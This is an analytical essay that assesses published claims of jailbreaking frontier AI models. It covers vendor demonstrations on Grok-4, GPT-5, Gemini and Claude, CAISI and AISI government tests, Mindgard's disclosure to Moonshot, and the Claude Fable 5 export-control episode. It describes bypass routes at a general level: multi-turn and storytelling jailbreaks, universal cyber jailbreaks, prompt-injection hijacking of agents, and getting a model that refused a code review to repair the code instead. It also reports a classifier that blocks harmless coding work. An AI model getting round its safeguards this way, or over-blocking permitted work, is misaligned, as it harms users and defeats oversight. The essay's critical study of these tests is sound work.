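FAR.AI made a comparison of this kind for Gemini. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports how often models tried to write persuasive text in favour of things such as mass murder and human trafficking. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro tried 35% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro tried almost every time on the same topics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had rates near zero on topics this plainly harmful. This is decent evidence that Gemini got worse in one respect while its rivals did well. It concerns persuasion, not weapons, so it doesn't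 settle whether AIM Intelligence's claim about Gemini is right.

AIM Intelligence attributes the success of its attack on Claude Opus 4.6 to a change from the previous version. Citing Anthropic's documentation, the firm says that the model now refuses only 14% of queries about AI safety research, down from about 60%, and that this change "inadvertently created a near-universal jailbreak vector". The firm doesn't mention running the same attack on the previous version, which would have been a simple way to test this explanation. If the attack had worked there too, the change in refusals could hardly be the cause.

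"Near-universal" is also a claim about breadth. AIM Intelligence says its attack worked "across multiple sensitive topics" but doesn't say how many topics or requests it tried, so readers can't tell how close it came to FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters.

### NeuralTrust's percentages for Grok-4

NeuralTrust published success rates for only one of the four models in these demonstrations, Grok-4. Pignati reports that the attack worked in 67% of attempts for the incendiary device, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin. If one success were enough to count a goal as achieved, the result would be three out of three, or an ASR of 100%. NeuralTrust deserves credit for not leading with that figure.

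Pignati doesn't say how many attempts the percentages are based on. They could come from as few as two successes in three attempts, one in two and three in ten. The exact 95% confidence intervals would then be 9% to 99%, 1% to 99% and 7% to 65%, and readers could conclude almost nothing from the three rates. With 30 attempts at each goal, the intervals would be 47% to 83%, 31% to 69% and 15% to 49%, and the incendiary device would clearly have been easier to get than the toxin. The researchers did the work by hand between 9 and 11 July 2025, so they probably made few attempts.

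The page is now marked "Last updated: October 2026". The rates seem to be the original ones, at least for the first two goals, because SecurityWeek reported the same 67% and 50% in July 2025. SecurityWeek also quoted the firm as saying that the last stage of the attack "typically succeeds within two iterations", after which the model either refuses or complies. In the current version, Pignati makes the stronger claim that it succeeded within two turns "in every case" where the first stage had succeeded. Even if that is right, it excludes conversations in which the first stage failed.

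The comparison with GPT-4o on the same page is also weak. Pignati lists 10% for GPT-4o, which he labels "hardened", against Grok-4's 30% to 67%. That compares a model without a system prompt to one with extra protection, and he does not name a test as the source of the 10%.

He also writes that multi-turn attacks succeed in 92.78% of "enterprise test environments", and credits NeuralTrust's own data for 2026. Cisco had earlier reported the same figure as its highest multi-turn success rate, on a single model, Mistral Large-2. A match to two decimal places is unlikely to be a coincidence. He credits another figure, that 73% of deployments have an exploitable vulnerability, to NeuralTrust's data in one place and to a survey by the research firm Gartner in another. These problems don't change what happened to Grok-4 in July 2025, but a buyer shouldn't repeat the page's general statistics without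 finding their source.

### What the clock measures

The times in the headlines range from five minutes to 48 hours, but they measure different things. NeuralTrust's 48 hours is the time between xAI's release of Grok-4 and the firm's successful attack, while the five minutes for Gemini 3 Pro is how long the attack itself took. Tenable gives 24 hours as an upper limit. These times therefore don't show that Gemini was easier to break than Grok-4.

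None of the firms counts preparation in the time it reports. For Grok-4, NeuralTrust combined its own method from June 2025 with one that Microsoft researchers had published in April 2024, so both methods existed before xAI released the model. Tenable used a version of the same Microsoft method, then 16 months old, on GPT-5.

SecurityWeek reported that NeuralTrust took two days to jailbreak Grok-4 and 24 hours to jailbreak GPT-5. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak* explains that NeuralTrust only had to adapt its Grok-4 attack from a month before. A team that reuses its work should be faster the second time even if the two models are equally hard to break, so the shorter time does not show that GPT-5 was weaker.

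Lumenova AI (2025) jailbroke GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in under an hour each, but added that "perfecting our initial prompt took much longer than the actual jailbreak." AIM Intelligence gives no such account of its own preparation, though it had published research on attacks before making either of its claims. In a company press release about its papers at ACL 2025, a language technology conference, chief executive Sangyoon Yu described that work as "attack blueprints we've seen succeed." It is unknown whether the firm used these methods on Gemini or Claude, but a team that already has working attacks has a head start on release day.

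Firms can likewise leave failed attempts out of the count. Pignati admits that Grok-4 flagged the researchers' early conversations and that they had to start again with a milder approach, which is more than the other reports disclose. A firm can also test several new models and announce only the one whose safeguards failed quickly. There is no evidence that any of these three firms did so, but readers could not tell from a figure such as "30 minutes".

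Time has some value as a measure. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute uses it, though he calls it "a pretty rough metric". His team needed about 10 minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later. The first attack was quick partly because of earlier preparation, since the team used a public attack it already knew. The gap is still informative because the same team attacked both models with the same kind of goal and reported both results. A vendor could make its own times more informative by publishing the hours of work (including preparation), the failed attempts, and the time the same people spent on the previous model.

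### Petrol bombs, nerve agents and smallpox

NeuralTrust and Tenable both got instructions for a Molotov cocktail, or petrol bomb, which SecurityWeek calls "a common test to prove a jailbreak". It suits that purpose well. Developers train their models to refuse the request, any reader can see that the answer is something the model should have withheld, and the firm gives away very little by describing the result. For much the same reasons it is weak evidence of danger. The device is crude and people knew how to make it long before chatbots existed. Neither firm reports comparing the model's answer with what a web search gives. (Tenable's opening paragraph calls the device "an explosive", which makes the result sound worse than it is.)

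Getting a model to explain how to make a petrol bomb is also weak evidence that it will help with more dangerous subjects. According to Davies in *State of Jailbreaks*, his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, because developers put special effort into a small set of requests. A model can therefore be well protected against helping with biological weapons even if people post its embarrassing answers about petrol bombs on the day of release. NeuralTrust's success rates for Grok-4 fit this pattern, at 67% for the incendiary device and 30% for the toxin, though those rates may not be reliable.

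AIM Intelligence's claims need much more checking because they concern the subjects where a failure would matter most. The firm says that Claude Opus 4.6 gave detailed instructions for making sarin and the smallpox virus, though further down it lists anthrax and smallpox. It calls the output "actionable" because the answers crossed into "procedural framing that would normally be blocked by safety systems". That standard measures whether the safeguard failed, and an answer full of mistakes could meet it.

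To tell whether the answer was dangerous, someone has to judge whether the instructions are correct, whether they leave out a step that a novice couldn't supply, and whether they add anything to what a library or search engine offers. A security researcher can do this fairly well for computer code by running it. For a pathogen or nerve agent, it takes a biologist or chemist, because a wrong procedure may look as convincing as a right one to anyone else. Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to make the answers worse, so a frightening transcript may well contain poor science. AIM Intelligence points to its team's papers at machine learning conferences but mentions no review by a specialist in chemical or biological weapons.

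Some press coverage was more confident than the evidence justified. Notebookcheck, summarising the Korean newspaper's report, described Gemini 3 Pro's smallpox instructions as "accurate and practical", but cautioned that there was no full dataset or detailed documentation. Android Authority wrote that the model had produced "code for sarin gas", which may be a mistranslation, since sarin is a chemical. None of the conversations were public, as Gizbot noted, so outside experts could not check them.

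A firm could get round this without publishing anything dangerous. It could show the transcripts privately to a qualified reviewer, then publish the reviewer's name and verdict and the number of answers reviewed. That would take longer than a few days, so a firm in a hurry could meanwhile say only that the model tried to answer a request about smallpox. This would still be worth reporting, because developers want their models to refuse these requests however bad the answer would be.

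Mindgard, which specialises in testing the security of AI systems, reported that jailbroken Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave advice on biological weapons and assassinations and volunteered further ideas. These researchers, too, did not establish whether any of it would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*.

### When to tell the developer

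Mindgard gave the developer, Moonshot, more warning than the other firms say they gave. According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a news report based on the BBC's coverage, Mindgard found in July 2026 that it could jailbreak Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July, followed up a week later and published a blog post on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment that month. Moonshot has since begun an internal review and is talking to Mindgard.

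The firm therefore waited 47 days. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* does not make clear whether that was early or late. One clause sets a 90-day deadline, which would have run to 25 October. Under another, Mindgard publishes 30 days after its first report, which would have been 26 August. The policy defines a reasonable effort to reach an unresponsive developer as at least three attempts by several methods over 30 days or more, after which Mindgard may ask an outside coordinator to help. The press account mentions only the email and the follow-up, though there may have been other attempts.

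Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing. This is consistent with Mindgard's result, because a model can refuse 99 requests out of 100 and still give way to a determined attacker, and Mindgard showed only that this could happen. To answer the claim, Moonshot would have to report how often its models refuse under attacks like Mindgard's.

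Jordà, Tenable and AIM Intelligence don't mention telling the developers before publishing, though they may have done so privately. Jordà left the operational details out of his post and AIM Intelligence didn't publish its prompts, but Tenable posted screenshots of its conversation four days after GPT-5's release.

The case for publishing early is that people are deciding that same week whether to use the model, and that a developer may ignore a private report. Moonshot's behaviour, as Mindgard describes it, supports the second point well. The first point is weaker, because Davies says his team has broken every model it has tried, so a careful buyer should already assume that a new model can fail. A failure rate with the number of attempts behind it would help that buyer, as would a like-for-like comparison with the model she uses now. These demonstrations provide neither, because NeuralTrust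 gave its Grok-4 rates without the number of attempts and compared them with a figure for a hardened GPT-4o.

The case for waiting to publish an attack is that the developer can add a filter or do more training before everyone has access to it. How much this matters depends on the attack and the subject. Tenable's method had been public for over a year and its subject was a petrol bomb, so OpenAI lost little if it got no notice. AIM Intelligence claimed to have a nearly universal jailbreak that produced usable instructions for biological weapons. If that was true, Anthropic should have received the transcripts well before the press release came out.

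A vendor can also write to the developer at once, tell the public soon afterwards that a certain kind of failure exists, and hold back anything that would help an attacker until the developer has responded or a deadline has passed. The deadline is necessary because a jailbreak rarely has a complete fix. Mindgard accepts filters, rewritten system prompts and retraining as remedies, but says that a remedy may not count as complete if simple rewording defeats it, a standard under which some reports might never close.

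Part of Mindgard's finding was closer to an ordinary software flaw. The firm believed that hackers could use a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 to run code on its computing infrastructure and connect to the internet. If that infrastructure is Moonshot's own, Moonshot can fix the flaw for everyone at once, and the usual practice of notifying the developer privately before publishing fits well.

Giving a developer notice before publishing an attack works poorly for models that people can download. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can improve its own service but can't repair their copies. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test of the model's hacking ability, gives K3's release date as 16 July and says that Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, the day Mindgard sent its first email. Notice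 would have been most useful before that date, when Moonshot could still have delayed the download. After it, giving Moonshot more time doesn't protect the copies already in circulation. Mindgard's general practice of publishing "reproduction guidance" after 30 days doesn't protect them either, and would give anyone with a copy a working attack.

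## Government and developer tests, and one outside review

Governments and AI developers also test models for jailbreaks, usually with more time and better access than a vendor has on release day. Their results support the vendors' basic claim that safeguards fail, and their tests of DeepSeek also support most of Cisco's comparison with American models. OpenAI drew much more favourable conclusions about GPT-5 than SPLX did. In June 2026, a report by Amazon researchers led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after the model's release, although the only outside expert known to have read the report thought the model had behaved as it should.

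### The American test of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025, eight months after Cisco's post. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI tested R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

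CAISI used attack prompts that were already public for its jailbreak tests. GovConExec reports that the DeepSeek models complied with 94% of the malicious requests and the American models with 8%. TechRepublic gives 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. The figures differ slightly, but the gap is more than 80 percentage points in both reports.

This supports Cisco's main finding that R1 was very easy to jailbreak and much weaker than leading American models. In one respect it is worse for DeepSeek, because an attacker would have needed hardly any skill. Cisco's team searched for attacks and tried up to 240 prompts per behaviour, whereas CAISI got nearly the same result with prompts that anybody could copy.

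Cisco's figures left it unclear whether R1 was worse than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and CAISI's evaluation doesn't settle this because it compared DeepSeek with newer models. It also can't test Cisco's idea that cheap training damaged R1's safeguards, because that would require a control model without reasoning, and V3.1 can reason too.

Filters may have widened the gap, as they probably did in Cisco's test. TechRepublic's statement that CAISI ran the models from their weights on local machines is probably true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, which anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4, so CAISI presumably reached those two through the companies' services, where a guardrail may block some replies.

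CAISI also tested whether prompt injection could hijack agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. GovConExec reports that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely than the American ones to be hijacked, and that hijacked agents sent phishing emails or gave away login details in the test environments. As with Enkrypt AI's ratio of 11, a buyer needs the two underlying rates to know how often hijacking happens.

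The US government had its own interest in the result. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, describes the centre as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* notes that the evaluation followed Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and that CAISI called the Chinese models "adversary AI". The evaluation also covered cost and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points, neither of which has much to do with security. But CAISI's jailbreak result is close to what Cisco and FAR.AI found with other methods, so political bias is unlikely to explain it.

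CAISI's findings were less one-sided when it later tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It called the model's safeguards and security "mixed". The model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But CAISI also found it potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

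### How GPT-5 could pass one test and fail another

Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI tested it on StrongREJECT. OpenAI also cites about 5,000 hours of red teaming. Microsoft tested the model too. SPLX had about a day to test it and gave it low scores.

Both measurements could be correct. StrongREJECT leaves the choice of attacks to the tester, so GPT-5 could do well against familiar methods and badly against SPLX's private set. The two tests may also score "safe completions" differently, since a vague reply counts as almost no success for the attacker under StrongREJECT but may have counted as a failure by the model in SPLX's suite.

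The 5,000 hours equal nearly three years of full-time work for one person. That is evidence of effort by OpenAI, but a buyer would also need to know what the testers attacked, what they found and what was still unfixed at launch. A thousand hours spent on biological weapons, for instance, would not help the furniture shop find out whether its chatbot will recommend a rival.

GPT-5 was one of the American models in CAISI's evaluation. If TechRepublic's range of 5% to 12% covers GPT-5, a government tester using public jailbreak prompts found that the model resisted about nine times in ten. That fits OpenAI's account and doesn't contradict SPLX, NeuralTrust or Tenable, which used other attacks. NeuralTrust and Tenable also needed only one success. GPT-5 probably resisted most attempts to reuse a well-known jailbreak but complied when people put in more effort.

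OpenAI has since become more cautious about easy tests. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a later family of models, explains that the company switched to harder prompts because scores on its standard ones had become "relatively saturated", meaning too high to show much progress. The main jailbreak test uses attackers who adapt over several turns, and it runs without the filters that protect the product. OpenAI calls those results "directional rather than definitive". A near-perfect score on an older public benchmark deserves at least as much caution.

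### Universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on Sol, the most capable of the family's three models, in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round up to launch. Some of them let the model work through long tasks on its own, including finding software vulnerabilities and developing programs to exploit them. AISI's researchers often developed a jailbreak within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its abilities on public hacking benchmarks.

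This finding is much more serious than a recipe for a petrol bomb, because the jailbreaks worked across a range of requests and AISI checked whether the model could still do the work afterwards. The model doesn't seem to have had the loss of quality that Souly and colleagues saw with strong jailbreaks. AISI had already found a universal jailbreak in the previous model, GPT-5.5, as The Decoder reported.

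OpenAI gave AISI's researchers help that an ordinary attacker wouldn't get. They could read the reasoning of the monitor that checks replies and the exact wording of the policy it applies, and they could see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Someone with this information can find a gap much faster than someone who sees only a refusal. So "within hours" is how fast an expert with inside information can work, and an outsider would probably need longer. But the same gap exists for outsiders, and anyone who finds it can pass the jailbreak on.

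OpenAI also gave similar access to four private red-teaming organisations, which tested for more than a month from 3 June. It reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. It also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip, or about 80 years.

OpenAI measured the best attack from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

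| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sol with no jailbreak and no blocking | 83.6% |
| Sol with the jailbreak and no blocking | 83.0% |
| Sol with the jailbreak, against the first version of the safeguards | 10.0% |
| Sol with the jailbreak, after OpenAI improved the safeguards | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. The last two show that the safeguards stopped most of the work at first, and all of it after OpenAI adapted them to this attack. Reporting a jailbreak this way is useful, and none of the rapid reports does anything similar. However, the 0% applies only to one attack that OpenAI already knew about, and AISI expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

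OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it assumes that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that if the attacker needs a new jailbreak for every exchange, the effort required rises exponentially. If an attack has 50 steps, each with a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that every step succeeds on the first try is about 0.5%. But an attacker who can retry failed steps will need only about 56 attempts on average, so the argument depends on OpenAI noticing the failures and closing the account. OpenAI does watch for such patterns, and may suspend or ban users. Its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cyber examples in a deliberately difficult test set.

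There is also no fixed definition of a "universal" jailbreak. OpenAI first checked whether its private testers' jailbreaks worked on "multiple examples", and longer tests followed. A jailbreak could therefore pass the first check and still fall short of FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters.

| Test | Time | Access | Aim | What readers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust on GPT-5 | Published the day after release | gpt-5-chat, no inside information reported | One harmful answer | A blog post about one success |
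| CAISI on DeepSeek | Eight months after Cisco's test of R1 | Downloaded models | Rates compared with American models | A government report with rates |
| AISI on GPT-5.6 Sol | Several rounds by launch | The monitor's reasoning, the policy and live classifier labels | Universal jailbreaks | A paragraph in OpenAI's card |
| Four private organisations on GPT-5.6 | More than a month | Similar to AISI's | Universal jailbreaks | OpenAI's summary, with no count of findings |

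The slower tests aren't always better reported. OpenAI doesn't give the number of AISI's rounds or a success rate, so readers know less about AISI's sample sizes than about Cisco's 50 behaviours. The finding also comes from OpenAI, which sells the model and wants to show that its safeguards are good enough for launch, so its report that they failed is more believable. AISI needs developers' cooperation to get this kind of access, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them.

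### What Amazon found in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for companies that want to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Amazon was one of the programme's first partners.

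Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 within two days of its release and described a way around its safeguards in an unpublished report. The most detailed public account of the report is *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a Luta Security blog post by the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris. Anthropic had sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She has run vulnerability programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon.

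By Moussouris's account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. She argues that defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that nobody can remove this ability from the model without making it worse at defence.

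Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that in one case the model produced code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited. This may be the same output that Moussouris calls a test script, since one way to check a repair is to try the attack. A headline calling it "an exploit" would still give readers a very different impression from one calling it "a test for a patch".

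### From a phone call to an export control

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another matter. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

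It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Officials say they had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, inside or outside the United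 States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

### Anthropic's reply: narrow, not universal

Anthropic answered the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company called the finding "a narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that was essentially a request to read some code and fix it, and said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. Testers from the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic itself had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones.

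That last argument is strong. Every demonstration by NeuralTrust, Tenable and AIM Intelligence would meet such a standard, and so would AISI's much broader findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released a month later.

Anthropic later divided jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets a reply that the safeguards block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one gets a particular kind of dangerous help, and a universal one gives access to a whole class of it. Anthropic counts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to 30 June as minor. Its classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, which creates what the company calls a safety margin. An attacker can therefore get answers to some blocked requests without obtaining anything dangerous.

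To support this, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. This is good evidence that Amazon's particular results gave an attacker nothing new. AIM Intelligence did not include such a comparison in its claims about Gemini and Claude.

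It is weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon used known and planted vulnerabilities, at least some of which were easy. Strong and weak models will both solve easy problems, so a test containing only those doesn't show whether the same technique would also have got Fable 5 to solve hard ones. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Showing this would require trying the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find, and Anthropic doesn't describe such a test.

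The exploit is also hard to place in the minor category. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which it wants Fable 5 to block, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Amazon's researchers did some of the work by hand, so the rule may not strictly apply. Still, the model produced something close to what its safeguards are meant to prevent, even if the exploit was harmless because every other model could write it.

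#### A scale for severity

The same post sets out a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- how many different targets or tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill he needs to turn it into an attack
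- how easily he can find out about it

If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0. Otherwise the four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a vulnerability discovered in December 2021. It would have been serious if a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell before anyone else, but a jailbreak that gets a model to find it today scores 0 because every scanner can do the same.

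If Anthropic's tests on other models are right, Amazon's finding scores 0 on this scale, however easy the technique is to use. Anthropic has an obvious reason to like such a rule, having just lost its best product for 18 days over a finding that the rule would have dismissed. The rule is still sensible, because it separates petrol bomb instructions that anyone can find with a search engine from the kind of help AISI got out of GPT-5.6 Sol. Oddly, it also means that a jailbreak of Fable 5 is rated less severe whenever a competitor releases a more capable model.

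### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons, not all of them about the jailbreak. On the day, one official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model.

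Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* contains the strongest version of the technical claim, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If this is true, the jailbreak was close to universal, and Anthropic and Moussouris both misdescribed it. But Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and Moussouris's account of the report describes nothing so broad. A senior official also complained to Fox Business that Anthropic had responded to the problem with "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

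Semafor reported a further suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. According to Nolan, it was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. No other department had done a review, and he said none was necessary. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Good safeguards can still have a dangerous flaw, so both statements could be true, and CAISI's own analysis would show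 whether they are.

The administration had also been in conflict with Anthropic for months. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied any connection, but Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's record raised "serious questions" about its motives. Officials did have reason to worry about this model, because Anthropic itself had been warning them how dangerous Mythos would be in the wrong hands.

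### How access came back

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier with the government's help, and reports that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases there were or whether they include reworded versions of the request.

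The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she complains that the people who most need help will now get a weaker model. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so an attacker who repeated Amazon's experiment today might well get much the same answers. The classifier is justified only if the technique could have led to something harder, and Anthropic's published tests don't settle whether it could.

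### What a reader of the report could judge

Moussouris had read the report, so she could see that the code was a test set, that the model had refused the direct request, and that people had done part of the work. She could also compare what Fable 5 produced with what defenders normally ask for. On that basis, she told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the research. Someone who had read only that Amazon had jailbroken a dangerous model could reasonably have imagined something as serious as a working attack on a bank.

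| Who | Knowledge of the report | Account of the finding | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Wrote it | None in public | Has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and sells cloud services to governments |
| Anthropic | Reviewed it | Minor, and other models can do the same | Valued at $965 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public |
| Moussouris | Read it at Anthropic's request | Ordinary defensive work | Runs a security firm and advises the Commerce Department |
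| Administration officials | Amazon shared it with them | A route to the model's full cyber abilities | In dispute with Anthropic since before the release |

Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic got into trouble, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate. Its researchers probably did see something they thought the safeguards should have stopped. Anthropic had a strong incentive to call the finding minor, and it chose the outside reader. Moussouris says that Anthropic isn't paying her, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, and her later criticism of the new classifier suggests that she was not simply taking the company's side. But she had long opposed export controls on security tools, and one reader's judgment is limited evidence.

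Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts called for an end to the restrictions. Moussouris writes that the colleagues who signed an open letter with her had not read the report. Their support therefore shows how much defenders value the model, but it is not evidence about what Amazon found.

Even the full report might not have settled the disagreement, because it seems to cover only the code that Amazon's researchers chose. An expert could use it to judge whether the reported outputs were dangerous. But someone would have to run a new test, with access to Fable 5 and a supply of undisclosed vulnerabilities, to find out whether the technique would work on a vulnerability that no other model can find.

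## Commercial interest and press coverage

Vendors give away their reports on new models and earn money by selling testing and protection. This commercial interest can influence which models they test, when they publish and what they tell readers to buy. Their findings can still be accurate. The American government's tests and Pelrine's work for the nonprofit FAR.AI later confirmed how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards in DeepSeek's models. The press spread the most striking claims, often without the details readers needed to judge them.

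### Advertising in the reports

Cisco's post on DeepSeek-R1 names the company's AI Defense product twice, first to explain the test method and later to explain why the test cost so little. In the summary, Cisco recommends "third-party guardrails", which are filters from a company other than the model's developer. Cisco sells such guardrails but didn't test R1 with one, so its experiment can't show how much one would help. Better evidence for filters in general appeared only in the team's later paper, where a model with a strict filter was by far the hardest to break.

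The sales message is stronger in SPLX's report on GPT-5. SPLX reports that its hardened prompt failed to raise GPT-5's overall score, then concludes that a runtime protection layer "like SPLX's Guardrails, is indispensable". It hadn't tested the guardrails, so it was using one product's poor result to argue for buying another. SPLX ends by advising companies to use hardening, red teaming and runtime protection, and lists its own products for all three directly below. SPLX's numbers don't support this advice, but it may well be sound, because a filter can catch replies that a system prompt fails to prevent.

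AIM Intelligence announced its jailbreak of Claude Opus 4.6 through EIN Presswire, a commercial press release distributor. EIN Presswire states below the release that it provides the content "as is" and accepts no responsibility for its accuracy. The release also describes how the researchers got a jailbroken Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write a satirical presentation about its own failure, titled "Jailbroken Fool Gemini 3". The stunt makes a good anecdote for a journalist, but the presentation isn't dangerous.

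AIM Intelligence also names OpenAI among its "partners and clients", and both models it announced breaking come from OpenAI's competitors. There is no evidence that the firm spared OpenAI. It could have removed the doubt by reporting whether it had tried the same attacks on OpenAI's models and, if so, what happened.

Sales language has one benefit in that it tells readers what the firm sells, and companies normally mention their products on their own blogs. Trey Ford of the security testing company Bugcrowd defended vendors' testing to Information Security Buzz in August 2025. He argued that vendors test each major release partly to verify "their value proposition", and that this also holds developers accountable and helps companies learn how to protect their systems. Bugcrowd itself benefits from this argument, but the purposes are compatible, since a firm that sells a filter for GPT-5 needs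 to know how GPT-5 fails.

### Publication dates and the news

Most new models make the most news when they are released, so a report's date can't show whether the vendor was responding to the release or to the news coverage. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Fable 5 are more informative because their biggest news came several days after release. As rough markers of that news, the table uses the market fall of 27 January 2025 for DeepSeek and the shutdown of 12 June 2026 for Fable 5.

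| Model | Released | Biggest news | Report | Days after release | Days after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 27 January | KELA, 27 January | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 27 January | Cisco, Qualys and Enkrypt AI, 31 January | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August | SPLX and NeuralTrust, 8 August | 1 | 1 |
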